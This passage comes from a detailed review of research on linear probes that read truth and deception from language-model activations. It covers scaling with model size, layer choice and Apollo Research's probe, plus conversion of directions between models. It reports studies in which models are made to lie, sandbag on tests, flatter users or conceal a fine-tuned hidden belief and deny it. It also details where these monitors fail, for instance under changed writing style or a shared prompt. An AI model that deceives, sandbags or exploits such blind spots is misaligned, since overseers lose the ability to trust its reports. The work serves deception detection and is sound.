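| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

At these rates, an eightfold increase in size would cut the error by 56% in Qwen3.5 and by 20% in Ministral-3. Model family can matter as much as a large change in size. At 8B, the error is almost twice as high in OLMo-3 as in Qwen3.5.

Some of the differences in slope may be noise, because most families have few sizes to fit. Wu and Wei tested this by fitting the law to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. With two models, α ranged from −0.08 (error rises with size) to 0.57. With four models, which covered at least a ninefold range of sizes, it ranged only from 0.17 to 0.25. The CC++ slopes for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 are within the range that Qwen2.5 produces over similarly narrow spans, so neither family is clearly different from Qwen2.5, but Qwen3.5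 and Gemma-4 do improve faster with size.

Training also affects how well a probe can read truth. With the last-token probe and a million labels, models from the older Qwen1.5 family had errors of 0.14 to 0.29, worse than every other family at a similar size. Wu and Wei also probed OLMo-3 at several points during pretraining. In the 7B model, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The 32B model's error was 0.103 at the end of its first stage, so the second stage helped the 7B model about as much as quadrupling its parameters would have.

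The slow improvement is consistent with the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, which memorised facts within a few steps but learned to separate true from false only much later. But OLMo-3 also kept learning facts throughout training, which alone could have lowered the error.

### Post-trained models

Truth is usually easier to read from a model after post-training, the further training on instructions and preferences that models get before companies deploy them. Wu and Wei tested this with the last-token probe only. For all seven Qwen2.5 models, the probe's error with 100,000 labels was 13% to 40% lower on the instruction-tuned version than on the base version. In OLMo-3, with a million labels, post-training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.096 for the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 for the 32B model. Nearly all of this gain was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which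 a model learns from example answers.

The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B may be exceptions. Their errors were 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that the law for Qwen3.5 base models gives at that size. But the law is based on models of up to 9B, and Wu and Wei did not probe a 27B base model, so the small gap may just be an extrapolation error.

The benefit of size is similar before and after post-training, with an α of 0.27 for the base Qwen2.5 models and 0.30 for the instruction-tuned ones. But the constant B drops from 281 to 16, so the instruction-tuned models get halfway to their lowest error with about one-eighteenth as many labels. When Wu and Wei applied the laws for base models to the instruction-tuned versions, the predicted error was too high in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average.

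Part of the gain may come from the test's format. Every statement appeared as a user's message in a chat, and the last-token probe read a formatting token just before where the model's reply would begin. Instruction training teaches a model to prepare an answer at that point, while a base model has had less training on this format.

### Predicting the next size

The laws are useful for planning if results from small models can predict how well a probe will work on a larger one. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the probe's error at the next size up. With the most labels available, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. These figures pool both probes, three families and six tasks, including sycophancy and detecting harmful requests as well as truth, so they are not specific to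 truth. Across all label counts, from 32 up, the share within 0.02 fell to 47%.

Predicting only one size ahead is fairly easy because neighbouring models differ little. Assuming that the next model will have the same error as the last one came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law.

A harder test fitted the law to Qwen2.5 models of up to 3B parameters and used it to predict the probe's error on the 32B and 72B models. With the most labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 15 of 22 cases, while assuming that error doesn't change with size was that close in only 5. This is good evidence that the trend extends to models much larger than those used to fit it, at least within one family. But 0.02 is large compared with the probe's error of 0.056 on true and false statements in the 72B model, so a developer would still need to test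 the probe on the large model before relying on it.

The laws can also help choose a probe. Laws fitted to Qwen2.5 models of up to 14B predicted that the CC++ probe would overtake the last-token probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

### Which layer to read

In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the last-token probe worked best between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers. The best layer was 16 of 24 in the 0.5B model, 19 of 28 in the 7B model and 64 of 80 in the 72B model. Reading the best layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest.

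Earlier studies read truth from layers much nearer the start. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, about 40% of the way through. They chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. This favours layers where truth accounts for much of the overall variation, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates the groups, even if the activations vary more in other directions. The studies also used different statements and read different tokens, so the difference in depth may have several causes.

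A probe trained on an early layer can look accurate without having learned truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested every layer in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

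Poulis and colleagues traced this to two directions in the activations. A general direction tracks truth whether or not a statement contains "not", while the second direction's relation to truth reverses when "not" appears. The second direction was dominant at layer 7, the two were about equally strong at layer 12, and the general direction was dominant in later layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 in the base version of the same model, so they might have found fewer failures on negated statements at a later layer.

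A similar change happens with depth in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. Comparing models at one relative depth is therefore risky. If the change finishes later in a small model than in a large one, the small model can seem to lack a general truth direction when it has one a few layers further on.

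The range of 64% to 80% of a model's depth is a sensible place to start in a new model. In a model with 32 layers, it covers roughly layers 20 to 26, and the city probes of Poulis and colleagues carried over well to negated statements at layer 25. But Wu and Wei measured the range only on factual statements in one family, and the best layer can depend on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became readable in later layers than the truth of simple facts.

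### What the probes might be reading

Larger models learn more facts, which could explain much of the fall in error with size. If a model never learned which military branch Bruce Darnell served in, no probe can recover the answer from its activations, so error would fall with size even if models of all sizes represented truth equally clearly.

Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset allows a partial check of whether knowledge explains the whole trend with model size. In each exchange, a user makes a factual claim and the assistant agrees, and the label records whether the claim is false. The dataset includes only facts for which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged both the true and the false version correctly. On these facts, each doubling of model size still multiplied the error by 0.75, a faster fall than on the full truth dataset. Size should have made little difference if knowledge explained the whole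 trend. However, only about one pair in eight passed the filter, and some could have passed through lucky guesses, so the smallest model may not have known all of these facts.

The probes could also be detecting plausibility instead of truth. Negated statements help distinguish the two, but all 37 sentence templates are affirmative. Testing on new relations does not rule this out, because Wu and Wei made the false statements the same way for every relation.

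Two of the test relations have an additional flaw. In the relation about given names, the spelling alone can reveal the answer. For example, it is easy to guess that Genichi Kawakami's first name is not Angelo. A classifier that saw each statement without its paired statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation.

Probes trained on simple statements can also fail on more complicated ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about whether two cities were in the same country and tested it on statements that required counting across five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the counting statements reached 0.82. The activations did encode whether the count was right, but mostly not along the direction the first probe had learned. Prompt wording also affected the probe directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements,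 the new directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. They did not test models above 9B parameters, so it is unknown whether these problems shrink in larger models.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models and concluded that common probes do not find a reliable truth direction that transfers and sometimes do worse than asking the model directly. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. A test with only true and false statements, like Wu and Wei's, cannot show how a probe would treat statements that are neither.

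Even a perfect truth probe would not reliably detect lying. In the truth dataset, the model reads a statement in a user's message and asserts nothing itself, and the label is whether that statement is true. Marks and Tegmark likewise exclude deception from their definition of truth. A truth probe could flag an honest assistant that quotes a myth in order to correct it, and miss a dishonest one that misleads a user with carefully selected facts. To detect lying, researchers train deception probes on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and the scaling laws for truth do not show how accurate those probes will be.

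## Do deception probes give the same results on smaller and different models?

Deception probes can work on small models and in several model families, but their scores depend more on the kind of deception than on the model. On the same test, probes usually do better on larger and newer models. But a probe that is nearly perfect on one kind of lie can rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones on another test, both in a model with 1 billion parameters and in one with 70 billion.

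### Apollo Research's probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research's 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The researchers made the training data by pairing each of a set of short factual statements with an instruction to be honest and then with an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction distinguished the two classes. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 22 of 80, leaving out the last few tokens of each statement. They also trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

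The tests were very different from the paired statements. Besides role-play, they included insider trading, in which the model plays a trader who hides an illegal tip from a manager, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately answers test questions wrongly. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, so the main probe transferred successfully to new datasets even though it was trained only on instructed statements of fact.

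Apollo Research nevertheless judged the probes' performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception, and warned that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could greatly change how many lies a probe caught at a given threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also found that the released code calculated the threshold incorrectly. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, so it should have been the 99th percentile of the average token scores for each response. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC values, which do not depend on a threshold.

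### Five smaller models

In an August 2026 replication, a researcher reproduced nine of Apollo Research's AUROC values exactly from its released scores, then fitted new probes to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe read the layer at the same relative depth as layer 22 of 80. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on each of three Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two.

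As noted earlier, these probes did well on unseen examples from their own dataset but, on average, no better than chance on the others. The most striking failure was from role-play to sandbagging, where every probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones:

| Model | AUROC, role-play probe on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
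| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

Reversing the scores would raise these values to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled examples of sandbagging. Larger models did not consistently do better. Among the Llama models, the probe's AUROC on role-play itself rose from 0.863 at 1B to 0.936 at 8B, but the 8B model had the worst reversal.

These results do not refute the 70B result, because the experiments differ in several ways. Apollo Research trained its main probe on instructed facts, while the replication trained its probes on the deception scenarios themselves. The 70B model also wrote all the responses, so the replication measured the smaller models' activations on another model's lies rather than their own. The replication averaged activations over the whole response, including reasoning that Apollo Research left out. No one has yet measured all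 the transfers among the three datasets on the 70B model, so that model might show the same reversals.

Probes trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.99 or more even in the 1B model, but a probe could do very well on this dataset just by recognising dangerous topics, which would not help it with role-play. The questions come from two benchmarks, MMLU and WMDP (a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons), and most of the deceptive answers are to WMDP questions. Classifying answers only by which benchmark the question came from gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

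### The same model with a different analysis

The reversal also depends on how researchers process the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on Apollo Research's other datasets. They used layer 15 of 32, whereas the replication used roughly layer 9, and they rescaled the activations differently. Their probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the replication, so its result was still poor but no longer reversed. It scored 0.706 and 0.874 on the two parts of the insider trading data.

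Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the 8B model lacked a signal that transfers or whether the probe had missed it. They ran PCA on the role-play activations and kept the 100 components with the most variance. A probe trained directly on sandbagging examples using these components reached 0.869, so they did contain information about sandbagging. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to pick about 14 of the components, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. This raised the score from 0.606 to 0.832.

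So even an 8B model contains directions that transfer from role-play to sandbagging, but ordinary training gives too much weight to others that do not. Finding the ones that transfer is difficult without examples of the new kind of deception. Using a language model to read descriptions of the components and pick those that seemed likely to generalise raised the sandbagging score only to 0.662. The same method raised the score on one part of the insider trading data much more, from 0.706 to 0.881.

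### When small models write their own lies

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested each model's probe on arguments the model itself had written for correct and incorrect answers to MMLU questions. The models were four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion, that are Qwen models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They applied the probe to the last token of each argument.

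Probes on the 1.5B models did no better than chance. On the ordinary 7B and 14B models, they reached 70% to 80% accuracy, and on the 7B reasoning model they exceeded 90%. The most accurate layer was about two-thirds of the way through each model, consistent with the range Wu and Wei found for truth probes.

The chance-level result at 1.5B seems to contradict the replication, in which a probe on a 1B Llama model reached 0.863 on role-play. This may be largely because the 1.5B model was tested on its own arguments, while every model in the replication read the same, more competent text from the 70B model. Small models are worse at following instructions to deceive. A judge model classified 66.5% of the 1.5B Qwen model's arguments as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but a weak argument for a wrong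 answer may still resemble a weak argument for a right one.

The tasks also require different knowledge. In *Caught in the Act*, the same question appears with arguments for right and wrong answers, so the topic doesn't reveal the label. A model that hasn't learned the right answer may have no internal sign that its argument is false. In role-play, the scenario can make a character's motive easy to infer, even for a model that has learned few facts. The two studies also used different measures, accuracy and AUROC, so the only meaningful comparison is between chance performance and clear success.

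Size still seems to help when the text is fixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger models yield stronger lie detectors in the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and in Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion. Those experiments used a single dataset of paired truthful and deceptive responses, so they don't show whether detectors from larger models transfer better to other kinds of lie.

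### One recipe on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made the broadest comparison, fitting a version of Apollo Research's probe, trained on instructed facts, to 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance should not explain the failures. They used separate questions to search for the best layer and type of classifier.

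The reported scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5. The table leaves out the mixture-of-experts models.

| Family | Balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.64; 8B: 0.74; 14B: 0.87; 32B: 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B: 0.89; 27B: 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B: 0.74; 27B: 0.81 |
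| Gemma 4 | E2B: 0.79; E4B: 0.83; 31B: 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B: 0.84 |

The method transfers to every model family in the table, but model size is a poor guide to how well. The 4B Qwen3.5 model scores higher than both the 32B Qwen3 model and the 70B Llama model that Apollo Research used to develop the method. The score rises by 0.25 from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3.5 4B, but by 0.06 from Qwen3.5 4B to Qwen3.5 27B.

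Cooney and colleagues compared the scores with a general index of model capability instead of parameter count. The rank correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four lie detectors they tested. Capability reflects training as well as size, and Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on the index while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scores 27. The trend therefore does not mean that adding parameters alone would improve a probe.

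The best probe also differs between models. Their second probe, called Did-You-Lie, reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it just lied. On Qwen3.6-27B, Did-You-Lie scored 0.88 and the Apollo-style probe scored 0.84. On Gemma-4-31B, Did-You-Lie scored 0.68 and the Apollo-style probe scored 0.95. Comparing probes on only one model can therefore lead to choosing the wrong probe for another.

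To test a different kind of lie, the same researchers then fine-tuned copies of two 27B Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The copies mentioned the hidden fact in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that they were lying and not just confused. On these 13 models, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, even though the researchers fitted a new probe to each one. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was a badly placed threshold.

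The Apollo-style probe's AUROC was only 0.68 even when an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B model received the hidden belief about gender in a prompt, so fine-tuning was not the only cause of the low scores. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on those prompted lies, but its median AUROC on the fine-tuned models was 0.75. The Apollo-style probe seems to detect this kind of secret poorly however the model acquires it, while the Did-You-Lie probe seems to detect it poorly mainly when the model learns it through fine-tuning.

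*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that covers both prompted and trained lying, gave similarly weak results. Cooney and colleagues summarise it as showing that Apollo-style probes were near chance in many settings, but they question some of its labels. An automated reviewer checked one set of the benchmark's Llama-3.3-70B responses and disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies.

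### Which kinds of lying share a direction?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined these failures in more detail on Llama-3.3-70B. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one dataset worked well on the other four. These probes also transferred to some of Apollo Research's deception scenarios.

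Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on each of two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy dataset, a user who claims to be an expert suggests an answer, and the model abandons its original answer to agree. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, meaning it tended to rank true statements below false ones.

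The second dataset's definition of lying is debatable, because it counts a model as lying when it says something true after being told to pretend, which is hardly deception. The probes' low scores on this dataset mostly show that probes trained on factual truth do not track what the user expects. The sycophancy result matters more in practice, because the model gives up an answer it had chosen when it was not under pressure.

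A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the failures show only that training on one dataset does not find a general direction, not that the model lacks one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist in the same activations, and that an ordinary probe picks up a mixture of them.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, so these blind spots are not specific to the 70B model. Post-training widened the gap at both sizes. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both models before post-training, but 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model afterwards. Two Qwen2.5 models changed in the same direction, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Wu and Wei found that post-training makes simple truth easier to read, but a developer cannot assume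 that it also makes every kind of lie easier to detect.

### How probe geometry relates to transfer

Ying and colleagues could account for almost all the differences in transfer with one number, the similarity between a probe trained on dataset A and a probe trained on dataset B. The usual cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activations alike. Their version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary more:

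similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose activations have two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite, but the weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give similar rankings because the second entry varies much less than the first, so both depend mainly on the first.

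Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of deception separately.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on B separates B's lies from honest statements almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with it will tend to do so too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on B, and therefore labelled examples of B, on which a researcher could test the first probe directly. Researchers can use the measure to help explain why a probe fails to transfer, but not to predict how it will perform on a kind of lie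 for which nobody has examples.

### Instructions and writing style

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, traced many failures to features that happen to accompany lying in the training data. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as flat-earther or medieval physician. They counted any answer that contradicted the normal assistant's belief as a lie, even if it suited the role.

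In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The researchers told the model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then used the probe to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B.

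| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructed facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row uses the same model and nearly the same recipe as Apollo Research's main result, but the probe does worse than chance once the prompt no longer gives the answer away. The model's size did not prevent this. The score of 0.170 suggests that the probe partly detects whether the model is doing as it was told. The probe may have learned this from its training data, where a true statement made after an instruction to be dishonest disobeys that instruction and is labelled "dishonest".

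The last row shows a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because its training data included similar conflicts. Its scores with role-play prompts are better evidence, since none of its training examples involved a persona. It was the only probe that stayed at or above 0.900 in both role-play tests on all three models. The older probes failed on the two Gemma models as well, often more severely. Here, better training data improved the results in two model families.

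Writing style can have a similar effect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) fitted probes to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model. AUROC fell sharply when the style of the text changed, and it fell more for the larger model. According to an online summary of the paper, the average AUROC over eight styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model.

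The apparent trend in those figures, that deception becomes harder to detect as models grow, came from narrow training data. When Kumar added some of the styles to the training data, the average score on styles the probe had not seen rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 at both sizes. The 27B model's probe was slightly better than the others until the style changed, so a near-perfect score on clean data is little evidence that a probe will work on other styles.

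### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

Varied data help most when the new examples resemble something in the training set. Kumar's probes worked on new styles, but the kind of lie stayed the same. Ying and colleagues' combined probe worked on every kind of lie tested, but it had been trained on all of them. Neither experiment tested a new kind of lie with a new motive.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using fine-tuned models instead of linear probes. They trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether a response was a lie, using half of their lie types for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not close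 the gap. Sandbagging was again among the hardest lies to detect after training on other types. Using a more flexible classifier than a linear probe therefore does not by itself make lie detection generalize to new types of lies.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends building a specialised probe for each threat an organisation cares about, instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used to create the training data explain 70% of a detector's performance, and that targeting particular kinds of deception improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios.

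The best training data for a probe can differ even between closely related models. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe on the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues. On their mixture of prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B.

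### Size, family or dataset?

The dataset accounts for most of the variation in these experiments. In the replication, changing the model changed the role-play probe's score on sandbagging by at most 0.12, from 0.157 to 0.273. Keeping Llama-3.1-8B and switching the test from role-play to sandbagging changed the score by 0.78. In Llama-3.3-70B, putting both answers after the same prompt lowered the score of Apollo Research's main probe by 0.42. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, by Kirch and colleagues, provides similar evidence. They trained probes for eight behaviours, and performance dropped most for deception when the subject matter changed.

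Model generation and family affect probe scores more than size does. With the same recipe and the same kinds of prompt, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across the models that Cooney and colleagues tested, and much of that variation was between models of similar size. The effect of size is clearest within one family on one dataset. The choice of layer and scaling can matter more than any of these, judging by the 0.45 gap between the two role-play probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

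This ranking is approximate, and it exaggerates the role of the data because researchers designed several of the datasets to make probes fail but didn't choose the models for that purpose. No study has varied model size, family, dataset and analysis together while having every model write its own lies. Such a study would also show whether probes on larger models are only better at detecting familiar kinds of lies or also transfer better to new ones.

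## Can a truth direction found in one model be used in another?

A truth direction found in one model can be used in another if researchers first convert it, but conversion works better for probes than for steering vectors. In a test on three models from different families, converted truth probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model itself, while converted steering vectors kept 44% to 69% of the effect of that model's own vectors. Directions have also worked without conversion between fine-tuned copies of one model. When researchers can't access a model's activations, they can have a second model read its text instead, but this detects only what the text reveals.

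### Why a vector cannot simply be copied

The first obstacle is that activations differ in size between models. Apollo Research's deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, while an activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries. The August 2026 replication tried a crude fix by cutting the larger model's probes down to the coordinates that the smaller models also have. Each shortened probe had a mean AUROC between 0.453 and 0.489, no better than guessing.

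Even when two models have the same width, a direction from one may not work in the other, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Suppose someone swaps the first and second entries of every activation in a model and adjusts all the parameters that read or write them. The model produces the same text as before, but the probe from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and constant −0.5, now receives (0.4, 1.2) instead of (1.2, 0.4). Its score for that true statement falls from 1.5 to −0.9, so it labels the statement false. Two models trained from different random parameters can differ by far more than a swap.

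Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested copying steering vectors without conversion, using Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. One vector was for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Without steering, Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 63.8%. Its own vector raised this to 91.2%, but the vector copied from Llama 3.1 lowered it to 56.0%. In 13 of 14 such tests, the copied vector left the probability between 44% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

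A truth direction transfers better between fine-tuned versions of one model, which share their starting parameters. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction on the original Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to that model and 14 fine-tuned copies. Across the 15 models, the AUROC on 200 new true and false statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But at a threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the direction caught a median of only 50% of cases.

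That result covers plain statements and fairly light changes to a model. Full post-training can have a larger effect. Ying and colleagues found that it moves a model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of truth. A probe from a base model could therefore still work on simple facts in the chat version but miss more of its sycophantic lies.

### Converting a vector with a linear map

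To convert a vector, researchers run both models on the same texts and save an activation from each. They then find the matrix W and constant c that best predict model B's activations from model A's:

h_B ≈ W h_A + c

Least squares chooses the W and c that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The texts need no truth labels. Researchers also have to pick which two layers to connect, usually at a similar relative depth.

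Suppose model A has three-dimensional activations, model B has two-dimensional ones, and three texts give these values:

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |

With c = 0, the best map turns (x, y, z) into (x + z, 2y), which fits all three texts exactly. A steering vector of (1, −0.5, 0.5) in A therefore becomes (1.5, −1) in B. The constant does not affect this result, because a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels.

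A probe needs a different conversion. Model A's probe scores A's activations, so an activation from B has to be mapped into A's space first. The least-squares map from B to A turns (p, q) into (p/2, q/2, p/2). Texts 1 and 3 have the same activation in B, so the map returns the average of their activations in A for both. If A's probe has weights (2, −1, 0), its score for a B activation is 2 × p/2 − q/2, or p − 0.5q, so the converted probe has weights (1, −0.5). In general, if R is the matrix of the map from B to A and w is the original probe's weights, the converted weights are Rᵀw, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped.

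Applying W to the probe's weights, as if they were a steering vector, gives (2, −2) instead. The B activation (1, 1.5) then scores −1 rather than the correct 0.25, which changes its label if the cut-off is zero.

The example also shows that a conversion can lose a difference between texts. In A, the probe scores text 1 at 2 and text 3 at 0, but in B both texts score 1, and no conversion can separate them.

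### Mapped vectors that match native ones too easily

Huang and colleagues converted steering vectors in both directions between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven concepts included hallucination and sycophancy, but not truthfulness or honesty. The table gives the average probability of the hallucinated answer, which the vectors were meant to raise.

| Target model | No steering | Native vector | Mapped vectors from the other two models |
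|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.4% | 89.6% | 89.8%, 89.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.1% | 62.2% | 62.2%, 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7%, 33.0% |

The mapped vectors match the native ones almost exactly, even in Llama 3.1, where neither vector had the intended effect. This match is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it seems, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same contrasting texts they used to compute the vector. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the map can usually reproduce the target model's activations on those texts perfectly. The mapped difference of means then equals the target's native vector, regardless of what the two models have in common.

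A harder test used a map fitted on texts about a different concept. For harmfulness, the effect then shrank in all six cases, though only slightly in one. The table gives the share of harmful outputs, which was at most 4% without steering.

| Target model | Native vector | Map fitted on harmfulness texts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 96% from Qwen2, 96% from Llama 3.1 | 94% from Qwen2, 36% from Llama 3.1 |
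| Qwen2 7B | 88% | 90% from Llama 2, 88% from Llama 3.1 | 42% from Llama 2, 32% from Llama 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% from Llama 2, 98% from Qwen2 | 38% from Llama 2, 64% from Qwen2 |

The models clearly share something, since even the weakest of these vectors made about a third of outputs harmful. But the last column is a better guide to what a general-purpose map preserves than the third column is.

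### Truth directions across three families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) avoided this problem and tested truthfulness directly. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used the maps to transfer TruthfulQA probes and steering vectors between the models. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Each probe adjusted that difference for how much activations vary within each group, which made it a much better classifier.

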